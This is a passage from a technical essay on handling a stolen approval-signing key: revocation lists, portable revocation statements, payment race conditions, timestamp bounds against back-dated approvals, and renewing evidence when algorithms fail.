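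*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) documents failures of revocation lists and live queries for the certificates that software companies use to sign Windows programs. Of 215 revocation lists, 13 were never available during the study, and 15 of 131 query servers were unreachable. One list disappeared because a certificate reseller let its domain name lapse, and anyone could have bought the name. Certificate authorities, the companies that issue certificates, also removed 278 revoked certificates from their lists. At least one did so because of a software flaw that dropped certificates once they expired.

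The two methods gave conflicting results for 19 certificates, which the list showed as revoked and the server reported as valid. Windows queried the server first and didn't check the list after a valid result, so it trusted malware signed with these certificates.

A short-lived credential expires on its own, so nobody has to distribute a revocation notice. *No Revocation Available for X.509 Public Key Certificates* (Housley, Okubo and Mandel, 2024) standardised a way to mark a certificate whose issuer publishes no revocation information. A company could issue Chen a credential for the approval key every morning at 09:00 and let it expire at 17:00. The thief's signature at 17:24:40 would then have failed, although nobody yet knew about the theft. With any of the other methods, the key would have stayed valid for the three and a half hours before Chen noticed.

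This protection depends on how Chen renews the credential. If the phone renews it automatically, or if Chen only has to sign a renewal request with the old key, a thief who can use the phone can renew it too. Renewal should require something that is not on the phone, such as a login from an office computer. The real Chen would also have needed to renew it before approving any payment after 17:00.

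Making approvals short-lived or single-use stops a thief from using old ones, but a thief who controls the key can still sign new ones. In *OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026), a device key signs a short-lived token that permits one action and works once. The requests in Schrock's example expire after fifteen minutes.

### A portable statement that revokes one approval

A company that withdraws an approval may need to prove the withdrawal to a bank or an auditor that cannot access its database. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026), another Internet-Draft, dated 27 July, defines a small signed record for this purpose. Anyone with the right public key can check the record offline.

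The statement covers a single receipt, commit (a record that an action is going ahead) or delegation of authority, and it does not revoke keys. If Chen's key had signed ten pending approvals, the company would need ten statements as well as the change to the registry.

Each revocation statement identifies its target by type, identifier and action hash. The hash is needed because an identifier can be reused. Suppose the company revokes an approval for a $24,000 payment, then approves a different payment under the same identifier. Without the hash, someone could use the old revocation to block the new payment. The revoker also signs their own identifier, the time the revocation takes effect, and a reason, such as "key compromise suspected".

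A verifier makes nine checks, and all of them must pass. They fall into five groups:

| Group | What the verifier checks | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Format (two checks) | The version is known, and the record has exactly the prescribed fields | Someone adds an unsigned field that software might act on |
| Target (one) | The type, identifier and action hash match the approval that the verifier holds | Someone uses a revocation of one action against another |
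| Revoker's key (two) | The verifier chose to trust this key beforehand, and the key identifier matches it | A stranger creates a key and "revokes" an approval |
| Time (two) | The statement has a valid effective time, and that time has arrived | A revocation without a date, or one for next week, takes effect today |
| Signature (two) | The signature is valid under the trusted key and matches the fields as presented | Someone changes the reason or time after signing |

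The revoker chooses the effective time, and the checks require only that it is not in the future. A company could sign a revocation statement at 18:00 with an effective time of 17:20, and the statement would pass. The effective time is therefore not good evidence that the company revoked the key before the payment at 17:25:02.

The July draft does not list the Authorization Bundle among the things a statement can revoke. Schrock defined the bundle in August as the package of signed contexts that the executor checks before a payment, and revocation would be most useful at that stage. A relying party can add the bundle type to its own settings, but other parties would not recognise it unless they did the same.

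A valid revocation statement proves that a particular revoker withdrew a particular approval, but the lack of one doesn't prove that an approval still stands. Whoever presents the approval can leave the revocation out, so however many statements the bank collects, it may be missing one that concerns Chen's wire. Schrock compares a statement to a single entry on a revocation list. To show that an approval is still good, the bank needs the equivalent of the whole list, signed by someone responsible for its completeness and recent enough for the bank's purposes.

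A revocation is final, so a verifier must not reject one because it is old. But evidence that nobody has revoked an approval starts to lose its value as soon as that evidence is signed.

### When revocation and payment happen together

Even with a current status list, a revocation can arrive in the short gap between the check and the payment. Suppose the payment system checks for a revocation at 17:25:01.2 and finds none. A revocation arrives at 17:25:01.6, and the system releases the wire at 17:25:02.0. The company can show that it revoked the approval before the money left, and the bank can show that it checked and found no revocation.

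To prevent this, the executor has to check for a revocation in the same atomic database operation that marks the approval as used, so that nothing can happen between the two. If a revocation arrives at the same moment, the executor refuses to pay if it comes before the operation, and the database records it as late if it comes after. Schrock forbids using a late revocation to relabel the payment as never begun. A late revocation also doesn't undo the payment, settle who is liable or authorise a refund.

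This works only if revocations and used approvals are in the same database, or in databases that share a protocol for ordering events. Comparing time stamps afterwards is unsafe because two computers' clocks can easily differ by more than the 0.4 seconds in this example. A system that cannot establish which event came first must refuse or report the result as indeterminate. It must not retry the payment, because the first attempt may have succeeded.

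Schrock requires the atomic step only at the point where a multi-stage approval leads to an action, but the same race can occur with any approved payment. The existing verifiers for these statements all come from one team, and none yet checks a portable statement and establishes its order relative to a payment in one transaction. Lee similarly requires a verifier to check revocation status and earlier use before an agent's action takes effect.

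### The cost of an indeterminate result

When the payment system cannot obtain a required status, the result is indeterminate and the payment is delayed, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the approval.

Windows has generally taken the opposite approach. Kim and colleagues found that it ran a signed program unless it learned of a revocation, even when the revocation list no longer existed. They recommended that Windows refuse in such cases. An attacker who can block the status service benefits from the permissive rule, because a blocked query has the same effect as a reply that the key has not been revoked. Under the strict rule, blocking the service can stop payments but cannot release money.

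How much the strict rule disrupts payments depends on how reliable the status service is. Suppose a company makes 10,000 approved payments a year and the service is available 99.9% of the time. About ten payments a year would run into an outage. If an approval's fifteen minutes run out before the service returns, the approvers have to sign again. If they have to do this often, they could get into the habit of tapping to approve without reading.

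For a single payment, the company can compare the cost of waiting with the risk of going ahead. At 5% annual interest, a delay on $2,400,000 costs about $14 an hour, or $329 a day. If 2 in 100,000 approvals came from stolen keys, as in the earlier invented example, the average loss from paying at once would be at most $48:

$$\$2{,}400{,}000 \times \frac{2}{100{,}000} = \$48$$

On these figures, waiting is worthwhile for up to about three and a half hours. The benefit may be smaller, since a status check detects a stolen key only if someone has reported the theft. It may be much larger, because an attacker could have caused the outage to hide a revocation. The calculation also leaves out penalties for late payment, which can far exceed the interest. A sensible policy would therefore give staff another way to confirm a large payment during an outage, such as calling the approver on a known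 number.

If the payment system keeps a copy of the key's status for 30 minutes, it can continue through many short outages and block fewer payments, but it may also accept a stolen key for up to 30 minutes after it is revoked. A company can reasonably accept an older copy for small payments and require a fresh status for the largest.

### Who may revoke

A certificate authority can safely automate revocation if the owner signs the request with the key being revoked, since a stranger without the key cannot forge the signature. Chen cannot sign such a request because the key is on the missing phone, but whoever has the phone might be able to.

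Cooper, in *A Closer Look at Revocation and Key Compromise in Public Key Infrastructures*, explains why a thief might want to revoke the key they stole. After signing some fraudulent messages, the thief could request revocation for a harmless reason, such as the owner no longer needing the key. Anyone who later checked the messages would then have no reason to suspect a theft. If the system publishes revocations made for harmless reasons only once a month, the request might also give the thief more time before the revocation is published, because badly designed software might reject the owner's urgent request if the key was already marked as revoked.

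An owner who regrets a purchase can also abuse the process by reporting the key as stolen in order to disown the purchase. Cooper therefore separates the revocation from the reason for it. The authority should revoke at once, record the reason as unspecified, and enter "key compromise" only after an investigation. It must be able to correct the reason later. For Chen's company, the record from 17:45 should state that Chen reported a loss, not that a thief had the key, because recording a theft would decide the dispute about the wire transfer before any investigation.

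A thief may also have used the key to obtain another one. Cooper describes systems that let an owner renew a certificate by signing with the old key, so a thief can replace the stolen key with a new one that only the thief has. Revoking the old key then doesn't stop the thief unless the authority also revokes every key that descends from it. Approval registries have a similar weakness, because in Schrock's design a group of enrolled approvers can vouch for new entries. After a theft, the company should therefore review every enrolment Chen's key has supported since 14:00.

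The bank has to decide whose revocations it will accept. Under the portable-statement draft, it must choose the revokers' keys in advance, and a signature shows who revoked an approval but not whether they were authorized to. If the bank trusts only the key on Chen's phone, nobody can revoke an approval once the phone is gone. It would do better to accept a revocation from any one of several people, such as the company's security desk, a second administrator, or Chen using a spare key. Even when a payment needs two approvers, one person can safely stop it.

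Making revocation easy also makes it easy to block an approver. Someone could prevent Chen from approving an urgent payment by calling the company and claiming that Chen's phone is missing. If the policy requires two approvers and the company has enrolled only two, one false report stops every large wire. With four enrolled, stopping them would take three false reports. An attacker might also file a false report to push Chen into account recovery, then call again to enrol their own key.

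The company can limit the damage by suspending the key until someone confirms the loss. Portable statements are final, so the company should not issue them based on an unconfirmed call. If it revokes a genuine approval by mistake, the approvers have to sign a new one.

### What happened with stolen code-signing keys

No one has published figures on how quickly companies revoke approval keys. The best comparison is code signing, where software companies sign their programs and criminals steal the keys to make malware look legitimate. People rely on these signatures for years, as they do with approvals, and an independent time stamp can keep a signature valid after its certificate expires.

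The industry's rules require a certificate authority to revoke a certificate within seven days of learning that someone has used it to sign malware, unless the owner gives a good reason for delay. Kim and colleagues measured the actual delay for 254 certificates by downloading revocation lists every day from April to September 2017. The average was 171.4 days, the median was 38, and the longest was 1,553. They counted from the day the antivirus industry first noticed the malware, which may have been well before anyone told the certificate authority, so the figures don't exactly measure compliance with the seven-day rule. But they include only certificates that the authorities eventually revoked.

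Many stolen keys are never revoked. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 11,797 certificates that had signed malware and found that certificate authorities had revoked 2,072 of them, or 17.6%. The comparable figure from 2017 was 24%, but it came from only 111 certificates, so the difference is weak evidence of a decline.

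Noticing the theft is a large part of the problem here too. Zhao and colleagues found that when malware was signed with a stolen key, an average of 66 days passed before it was first detected on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. In 78% of cases, the certificate was still used to sign harmless software after the theft, which suggests that the owner did not know about it. Kim and colleagues estimated that even a large antivirus company could see only about 36.5% of the certificates that criminals were using.

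Revocations sometimes failed because the certificate authority chose the wrong date from which signatures stop counting. If it chooses the day it issued the certificate, every program signed with that certificate becomes untrusted, including the owner's legitimate ones. A later date can spare those programs, but any malware with an earlier time stamp also stays valid. Kim and colleagues found 45 certificates whose dates were too late, which left 250 malicious files valid, although the paper's summary gives 62 certificates and 402 files. The largest error was 1,019 days. Zhao and colleagues found wrong dates on 322 of the 1,354 revoked certificates in the newer data, or nearly a quarter.

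Chen's company faces the same choice when it sets the end time of the old registry entry.

Zhao and colleagues also describe "ghost certificates", which nobody can revoke any more. A certificate authority has to sign its revocation lists, and Windows expects it to use the same intermediate key that issued the certificates. Once that key's own certificate expires, or the company closes, the authority may be unable to publish further revocations. Of 9,725 abused certificates that remained unrevoked, 3,789 met these conditions. The same could happen to an approval registry if the organisation destroyed the registry's signing key, or lost it in a merger, while relying parties still accepted the approvers' keys. A successor key that the relying parties had agreed in advance to trust would prevent this.

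Unlike a certificate authority, a company has perhaps a few hundred approvers, knows them personally and can call them, so its delays should be much shorter than 171 days. But it would learn of a secretly copied key much as the software companies did, when somebody found a signature that the owner had not made.

### Withdrawing a whole device model

Researchers sometimes discover that a particular device model can leak its keys, as they did with older YubiKeys in 2024. A company that uses the model then has to find every approval key stored on those devices and decide whether to keep accepting each key, even if no device has been lost.

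The FIDO Alliance's Metadata Service publishes a signed file that lists authenticator models by the 128-bit model number that appears in an attestation. An entry can include dated warnings, for example that attackers can bypass user verification, extract keys remotely or with physical access, or misuse a stolen attestation key. The Alliance can also mark a model as revoked.

These warnings do not disable any keys, so each company has to download the file regularly, compare it with its own enrolment records and end the affected registry entries itself. The delay therefore includes the time researchers and the manufacturer take to confirm the flaw, the wait for a new edition of the file, and the company's own response time.

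The search depends on the attestations from enrolment. Many synced passkeys come without an attestation, so the company may miss them. The model number may also be too broad to identify the affected keys. The 2024 flaw affected YubiKeys with firmware before 5.7, and a company whose records do not distinguish firmware versions would have to inspect the devices or replace them all.

How fast the company should act depends on the flaw. If attackers can extract keys over the internet, the company should suspend every affected key immediately, even if that stops all large payments for a day. The YubiKey attack requires physical access to the device, so a company could first replace the keys of people who approve the largest payments or have recently mislaid their device, then replace the rest over the following weeks. It should keep spare devices of a different model, because a spare from the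 same series would have the same flaw.

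## Telling whether a signature was made before the theft

After the revocation, Chen's company, its bank and its auditors still hold every approval the key signed earlier. They want to keep relying on the ones Chen made before the phone disappeared, but they can't identify those from the signatures, because a WebAuthn authenticator adds no trusted time to the data it signs. The dates in an approval come from the software that prepared the request.

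Back-dating means signing with a stolen key and giving the signature a time before the theft. Suppose an employee of the operator changed a supplier's bank details on 12 May without Chen's approval, which the policy required, and auditors are about to ask for the approval. On the evening of 9 June, the employee has Chen's phone and knows the passcode. The employee prepares a request for the May change, enters 12 May as the date of issue and sends it to the phone, which checks the passcode and signs. The auditors then receive a valid approval that appears to be four weeks older than the theft.

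### Why neither simple rule works

The company could treat every signature by a revoked key as void. This would invalidate the forged May approval, but also every genuine approval Chen had given since January, and the company would lose its evidence for those payments. Financial Cryptography's *on Revocation of Signing Certs and Public Key Signing itself* (2008) reports that some software worked this way, and points out that key owners could exploit it. Someone who regretted selling a house could falsely report the signing key as stolen to cast doubt on the sale.

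*Protecting Public Keys and Signature Keys* (Denning, 1983) described the same trick 25 years earlier. A user who deliberately discloses a private key gains an argument for disowning everything signed with it.

The company could instead accept every signature dated before the revocation. An honest approver's records would remain valid, but the company would also accept any approval a thief forged and backdated. In the 2008 post's example, a thief uses the stolen key to sign a sale of the owner's house for a dollar and backdates it by a few years.

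Both rules depend on a date that the person with the key can choose. In Denning's design, a central server therefore adds the time to each signature, signs the result and records it in a log on a write-once medium, such as an optical disk. A signature that isn't in the log is not binding. Even an attacker who took over the server could not add a backdated entry, because new records can't be inserted between existing ones.

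### Dating a signature from both sides

Nobody outside the phone observes the moment of signing, but other evidence can place it between two known times. If the signed data include a value that nobody could have known before a certain moment, the signature must be later than that. If an outsider recorded having received the signature, it must be earlier than the record:

$$t_{\text{fresh value}} < t_{\text{signing}} < t_{\text{outside record}}$$

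*Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* (Barker, 2009, NIST SP 800-102) describes several ways to establish when a signature was made. In one, the verifier sends the signer a new random number, the signer signs it together with the message, and a trusted timestamp authority then signs the signature together with the current time. In another, the signer obtains a timestamp before signing, includes it in the signed data, and obtains a second timestamp afterwards. The interval in which the signature could have been made is shortest when the last timestamp immediately follows the signature.

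NIST (2025) has withdrawn Barker's recommendation, saying that two other standards, ANSI X9.95 and ISO/IEC 18014, now have fuller guidance on timestamps. The withdrawal doesn't affect the logic of the two bounds.

Only the later bound prevents back-dating, because the dishonest employee can put old values into a new request but cannot arrange for an outsider to have seen the signature in May. The earlier bound prevents someone from passing off an old signature as new. It can also help an approver who lost a phone at a known time by proving that the signature came after the loss.

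Two fields in Schrock's signed context can help establish the earliest time a signature could have been made. One is a random value that the payment system issues and records for each attempt, and that appears in both approvers' copies. The other is the hash of the most recent receipt in the log. Nobody could have computed that hash before the receipt existed, so Chen must have signed after that. For either field, a verifier still needs good evidence of when the value first existed, and the operator's own statement adds little.

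The usual tool for establishing the latest time a signature could have been made is an RFC 3161 timestamp, defined in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain et al., 2001). The requester sends a hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result, called a token. The authority never sees the document, and the token does not identify the requester.

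The timestamped hash has to cover the signature. If the company timestamps only the agent's proposal to pay, the token proves only that the proposal existed at 17:21, and a thief could still sign the same proposal a week later.

#### What a log adds

A log puts receipts in order, but it may not date them closely. In the specification's sample receipt, the log had 90,210 entries when the operator signed its head, and 1,797 of them came after Chen's. If the log grows by 1,000 entries a day, the operator signed that head almost two days after the payment. A closer bound would require a head signed within the first few minutes after 17:25.

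The sample head also has no time field, so somebody outside the operator must have recorded when they received it. *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)* (Schrock, 2026), a separate Internet-Draft, defines a cosignature for such a witness. The witness signs the head with its own key to prove that it saw the head, but the cosignature's required fields don't include a time either. A verifier therefore needs the witness's own dated records or an RFC 3161 token over the head.

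Later records can also be evidence of when something was signed. In a digital money system designed by the 2008 post's author, every transaction contained the hash of the original contract. Anyone disputing the contract's date would have had to dispute every later transaction too. Schrock's receipts work similarly. If a colleague approves a payment after Chen, and the context contains the hash of Chen's receipt, the colleague's key has signed data that could not have existed before Chen's approval. A forger inserting a false receipt into that sequence afterwards would need new signatures from everyone who signed later.

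Financial Cryptography also argues that once a system needs outside evidence of time, a public-key signature adds little to a timestamped hash. The post concedes that a hash does not show who made it. This is a serious gap for approvals, because an operator could invent an approval and get its hash timestamped, but could not produce Chen's signature.

### Four minutes on 9 June

The bounds can be worked out for Chen's signature with two invented records. Suppose the payment system noted that it issued the random value at 17:21:05, and the bank obtained a timestamp on the signature at 17:25:10, a few seconds after the payment. The timestamp authority states an accuracy of one second. Under RFC 3161, adding the accuracy to the stated time gives the latest moment at which the authority can have made the token, so

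$$17{:}21{:}05 < t_{\text{signing}} < 17{:}25{:}11$$

The interval is 4 minutes and 6 seconds long. The signing time in the receipt, 17:24:40, falls inside it, but the interval doesn't confirm that exact time.

This rules out the possibility that someone made the signature the next day and back-dated it, or reused one that Chen had made in the morning. Anyone who trusts both the payment system's record and the timestamp authority can now rely on a time that previously depended on an unsigned field.

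The dispute is still open because Chen last saw the phone at 14:00 and noticed it was missing at 17:30, and the whole interval in which the signature could have been made lies between those times. To learn whether the signature came before the theft, an investigator also has to find out when the phone was stolen.

| Evidence about the phone | Order of events | Effect on the dispute |
|---|---|---|
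| A camera shows a stranger taking it at 16:10 | The theft came first | Strongly supports Chen |
| A camera shows a stranger taking it at 17:23 | Either is possible | None, unless someone can narrow the interval |
| A camera shows a stranger taking it at 17:27 | The signature came first | This theft cannot explain the signature |
| Nothing after 14:00 | Either is possible | None |

Even at 17:27, the bank would not have proved that Chen approved the wire, because a colleague could have borrowed the phone earlier or the screen could have misled Chen.

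A narrower interval would help only if the theft happened within those four minutes. Paying for better timestamps would do little for Chen's company in this dispute, but a record of when the phone was last unlocked, or where it was, might settle it. Timestamps are much more useful against the forged May approval, where the false date is four weeks off.

### A back-dated approval and the offline check

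Two of the six steps in Schrock's procedure for checking a receipt offline concern time. The auditor confirms that the key's registry entry was valid when the operator issued the request, and that the signing and payment times fall between the issue and expiry times.

The receipt itself supplies all four of these times. The employee who forges the May approval can fill them in as follows:

| Field | Forged value |
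|---|---|
| Request issued | 12 May, 09:00:00 |
| Approver signed | 12 May, 09:03:10 |
| Action committed | 12 May, 09:04:00 |
| Request expires | 12 May, 09:15:00 |

Chen's registry entry was valid throughout May, and the other times are in the right order, so the receipt passes both steps. Passing shows only that the dates are consistent with one another, and any careful forger can choose consistent dates.

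The proof that the receipt is in the log is harder to forge, and a thief who has only the phone cannot produce one. The operator's employee might submit the false receipt to the log on 9 June, but it would then appear among the June receipts with a May date. Schrock's steps do not include comparing a receipt's position with its date, so the auditor would have to think of checking this. If the employee also controls the log's signing key, they can sign a new head for a rewritten log that has the false receipt in the right place. An auditor with only the receipt and the log's public key could not expose this, but one who had also kept a head from May could, because the operator could not prove that the rewritten log extends the old one.

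In a passage added to the same specification in version 12, Schrock acknowledges that an offline verifier cannot tell an early signature from a back-dated one if it has only an ordinary signature and a time stated by the signer. A relying party that needs to know the order must have either independent evidence, such as a log head it accepted earlier or an outside timestamp, or a signing scheme that keeps a thief from signing for past periods. If the required evidence is missing or ambiguous, the verifier must report the result as indeterminate.

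The two passages are consistent only if the offline check does not establish when the approver signed, which is easy to miss in the specification. The text accompanying the six steps calls a receipt "evidence of validity at commit time", but a forger can write the commit time. None of the six steps requires outside evidence of the order of events, so software that implements exactly those steps will accept the May forgery. It would be safer for a verifier to report both whether the signature is valid and what evidence outside the receipt, if any, establishes its date.

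The phone's signature counter can also help reveal a backdated approval. Suppose Chen's genuine approvals just before and after 12 May have counts of 40 and 41, but the forged one dated 12 May has a count of 58 because the phone signed it in June. The employee cannot change the count because it is part of the signed data. This test works only if the phone keeps a counter. A thief who had extracted the key could write any number, though the numbers that would fit a May approval might already be in use.

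### A proof about approvals accepted before a key leaks

Version 12 also describes a computer-checked result about approvals that somebody accepted before the key leaked. In Schrock's Tamarin model, a run of the protocol is a sequence of events, such as a person passing user verification, a key signing, a verifier accepting the approval, and an attacker learning a key. The result concerns any approval that a verifier accepted before the first key exposure:

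$$t_{\text{acceptance}} < t_{\text{first exposure}} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{user verification and signing both happened before } t_{\text{acceptance}}$$

The verification and the signature must also match the exact context that the verifier accepted. Until an attacker has the key, only the authenticator can produce a valid signature, so a later leak does not invalidate a signature that was verified before the theft. A bank that checked and recorded one of Chen's approvals in May does not have to discard it because someone extracted the key in June.

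The result assumes that acceptance came before the exposure, which is usually what a verifier needs to establish. If an auditor first sees the May approval in July, their acceptance comes after the exposure, so the result doesn't apply. Schrock says the result does not prove that an offline verifier can detect back-dating, that any clock is right, or that the key is still acceptable.

It also has little bearing on a stolen phone. In the model, a key is exposed when the attacker learns it. A thief who types Chen's passcode can use the key without learning it, and the phone records a successful user verification. The bank accepted the wire at 17:25:02, apparently before anyone had extracted the key, so the bank can conclude only that somebody passed the phone's check.

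Schrock distinguishes two results a verifier may report. Historical acceptance means that an approval met the policy and status information recorded at an earlier time. Current acceptance means that it meets today's policy and status information. Suppose the beneficiary's bank returns the $2,400,000 on 11 June because the account is closed, and the company asks its bank to send the money again. The company's bank can truthfully record that it accepted the approval on 9 June, but it must not use that record to justify a new payment, because the company has since revoked the key.

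### How certificate systems handle the same problem

Chen's key has a registry entry and no certificate, but the rules certificate systems use for old signatures can be adapted to it.

Adams and colleagues give a basic procedure in which the signer or recipient obtains a timestamp on the signature within minutes or hours. A verifier later checks that the timestamp falls within the certificate's validity period and that any revocation came after it. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, 2003) states the same rule and concludes that such a timestamp proves the signer's certificate was valid when the signature was made.

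Under this rule Chen's signature is valid because its timestamp, 17:25:10, is earlier than the revocation at 17:45. But the thief may have had the phone since 14:00, and the procedure compares the signature only with the revocation.

RFC 5280, the IETF's standard for certificates and revocation lists, addresses this gap by letting the issuer enter an invalidity date next to the revocation date. The invalidity date is when the issuer knows or suspects that the key was compromised, and it may be earlier than the revocation date. For Chen's key, the revocation date would be 17:45 and the invalidity date could be 14:00. That would warn the bank about every signature made between those times, but the 14:00 time again comes only from Chen.

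The European standard ETSI EN 319 102-1, which describes how to validate electronic signatures, relies on proofs of existence, usually timestamps, which show that an object such as a signature existed at a certain time. The validator starts by assuming that the signature was made at the moment of checking, and moves that time back only as far as the proofs allow. If the certificate has been revoked and no proof shows that the signature is older than the revocation, the result is indeterminate, and the standard has a specific code for this case. Schrock's version 12 calls for this behaviour, but the six offline steps omit it.

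A system can also give signers a fixed period to report a compromised key. Adams and colleagues mention such policies, under which nobody can fully rely on a signature until the period ends. Denning proposed that a signer should win any dispute if the log shows a report of compromise within a set interval after the signature. In Denning's sample log, the report comes about 17 hours after the signature.

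| Rule | What the verifier compares | Result for Chen's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp before revocation | 17:25:10 with 17:45 | Valid |
| Timestamp before invalidity date | 17:25:10 with 14:00 | Not shown to be older than the suspected theft |
| Proof of existence, if the bank had no timestamp | Nothing with 17:45 | Indeterminate |
| One-day reporting interval | 17:25:10 with Chen's report at 17:40 | Chen may disown it |
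| Ten-minute reporting interval | 17:25:10 with Chen's report at 17:40 | Chen may not disown it |

The events are the same in every row, but the results differ, and none of the rules establishes who held the phone. With a reporting interval, the result depends on how quickly Chen reported the phone stolen, so an honest victim who is slow to notice a theft does worse than someone who immediately reports a false one.

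#### When the timestamp authority fails

A timestamp is itself a signature, so a thief who steals a timestamping authority's key can back-date anything. Adams and colleagues say that no timestamp made with a compromised key can be trusted any longer, including the old ones. A complete record of the timestamps the authority issued may help to separate the genuine from the false, and so may a second timestamp from a different authority. An approval worth millions justifies getting timestamps from two unrelated authorities. If an authority revokes its key because it is retiring it, the old timestamps stay valid, provided that the authority states a harmless reason for the revocation. If it gives no reason, verifiers must treat all of them as invalid.

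#### Shell and chain models

Certificates usually come in chains, in which one authority vouches for another and the last one vouches for the signer. There are two models for deciding whether a chain is valid. In the shell model, every certificate must be valid at the same moment, usually when the verifier checks the signature. In the chain model, each key only has to have been valid when its owner used it.

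Suppose an authority's certificate expires on 31 March 2026. On 1 February the authority certifies Chen's key for two years, Chen signs an approval on 9 June, and an auditor checks it on 1 July. Under the shell model, the approval fails because the authority's certificate has expired. Under the chain model, it passes because the authority's certificate was valid in February and Chen's was valid in June. The approval would also fail under a variant of the shell model in which both certificates must be valid at signing rather than at checking.

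The chain model suits records that people need for years, but it gives a thief another way to back-date. If someone steals the authority's expired key in May, they can certify a false key for Chen and date the certificate 1 February. A verifier would need independent evidence that the certificate existed before 31 March. A company faces the same choice when it retires the key that signs its approver registry.

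### When an algorithm fails for every key at once

Rules about stolen keys are designed for cases where one key is compromised and the others are still secure. If somebody finds a fast way to compute private keys from public ones, every key of that type is compromised at once. Chen's spare key and the second approver's key would be as exposed as the one on the phone, since anyone with a receipt or access to the registry could get the public keys. The compromise would date from the day someone first found the method, and there would be no theft to report.

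Schrock's approvers sign with ES256 or Ed25519, and the operator and the log's witnesses use Ed25519. These are all elliptic-curve signatures, so an attacker who could break such signatures in general could forge both Chen's approval and the records that are supposed to date it.

#### The announcement of 5 December 2026

This possibility became more pressing in December. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI report that each company, working independently, discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Both made the discovery during tests of unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms that use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum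 computers.

The statement names no algorithm. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that it does not say whether elliptic-curve mathematics is affected. The announcement therefore does not establish whether Chen's key is broken or safe. The US government's notices are hard to reconcile. One, from the National Security Agency alone, refers to "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while a statement by three agencies on the same day found no immediate and widespread threat.

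If ES256 turned out to be among the affected algorithms, an auditor checking an old signature would also want to know when forgery became possible. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods, and The Rupture Brief adds that they are also withholding exactly when they made the discoveries. Even those dates would not settle the question, because someone else could have found the same weaknesses earlier and kept quiet.

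Other failures are gradual. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the agents made it cheaper to forge signatures from 1024-bit RSA keys, an old, short type, while keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Any archive that still depends on timestamps signed with 1024-bit keys has little time left to protect them.

#### Renewing evidence before it expires

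Archives deal with ageing algorithms by adding a new timestamp before the old one becomes forgeable. RFC 4998, an IETF standard from 2007, defines a format for this, and Schrock's evidence-record draft adapts it to approval receipts. Schrock cites rules, such as the EU's DORA regulation for financial firms and the US health-privacy law HIPAA, that require companies to keep such records for five or six years, during which an algorithm could fail.

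The first timestamp covers a hash of the receipt, and each later one covers the whole of the timestamp before it:

$$T_1 = \text{timestamp over SHA-256(receipt)}$$

$$T_2 = \text{timestamp over SHA-384}(T_1)$$

Suppose the bank obtains $T_1$ in June 2026 with an elliptic-curve signature, and $T_2$ in March 2027 with a post-quantum one. In 2031 somebody publishes a way to break elliptic-curve signatures. A forger can now forge an approval by Chen and a matching $T_1$, both dated June 2026. The forger cannot make a matching $T_2$ dated 2027, so a verifier can still tell the bank's record from the forgery. If the bank had waited until 2032 to obtain $T_2$, it would not rule out a forgery, because a forger could have made both the approval and $T_1$ in 2031.

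Schrock says that a chain of timestamps cannot prove that each renewal came in time. Checking this requires knowing when the old algorithm failed, and the December announcement shows that this date may be secret, so it is sensible to renew early.

The draft has a weakness if the hash function fails. $T_2$ covers $T_1$, and $T_1$ contains only the SHA-256 hash of the receipt. If an attacker could construct a different receipt with the same hash, both timestamps would fit the false receipt as well as the real one. RFC 4998 handles this case with a second kind of renewal, in which the archive hashes the original data again with a new function. Schrock's draft has no equivalent, although a company could get the same protection by starting a second record with a SHA-384 hash of the receipt while SHA-256 is still sound. Nothing suggests that SHA-256 is close to failing in this way.

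The software also needs work before it can help if today's signature algorithms fail. The draft allows post-quantum signatures in renewals "once profiled", meaning nobody has yet specified how to use them. Only the JavaScript verifier can check RFC 3161 timestamps, and it accepts only RSA and elliptic-curve signatures on them, so a company that obtained a post-quantum timestamp now would have to store it until the software could check it.

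Until then, an RSA timestamp at least uses different mathematics from Chen's elliptic-curve key, so one discovery is less likely to break both, although a large quantum computer would. A company could also date its receipts without signatures by printing the root hash of its receipt log in a widely read newspaper such as the *New York Times*, as Denning suggested doing with public keys. This would show that every receipt under that root existed by the publication date. To fake that evidence, a forger would have to alter library copies of the newspaper or break the hash function.

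Newer algorithms can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No production system was affected. An archive that renews its evidence with two post-quantum algorithms from different branches of mathematics could still rely on that evidence if either algorithm failed.

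## Limiting and detecting what a stolen key can sign

Revocation begins when somebody reports a theft, and a timestamp is of little use unless an investigator knows roughly when the theft happened. If someone copies Chen's key while Chen still has the phone, nobody reports a theft, and the payment system keeps accepting signatures made with the copy. When Just and van Oorschot wrote *Addressing the Problem of Undetected Signature Key Compromise* (1999), they knew of no earlier published work on this situation.

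They point out that any fixed rule for disputed signatures is then unfair, either to a recipient who accepted the signature in good faith or to a key owner who could not have noticed the theft.

Their remedy is for recipients to accept a signature only if a trusted register, an online service that the approver and the bank both trust, has also confirmed it. They describe two ways for the register to do this.

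### A second secret in a different place

In one version, the approver and the register share a secret key *K*, which is separate from the signing key. For Chen it would work like this:

1. Chen's phone signs the approval, which produces the signature *c*.
2. Chen's software computes a message authentication code over *c* with the key *K*, and sends both to the register.
3. The register computes the code again with its own copy of *K*. If the two codes match, it signs *c* and returns that signature, *r*.
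4. Chen's software checks *r* and sends the approval, *c* and *r* to the payment system.
5. The payment system accepts the approval only if both *c* and *r* are valid.

A thief who has only the signing key can produce *c* but not the code, so the register never confirms the forgery.

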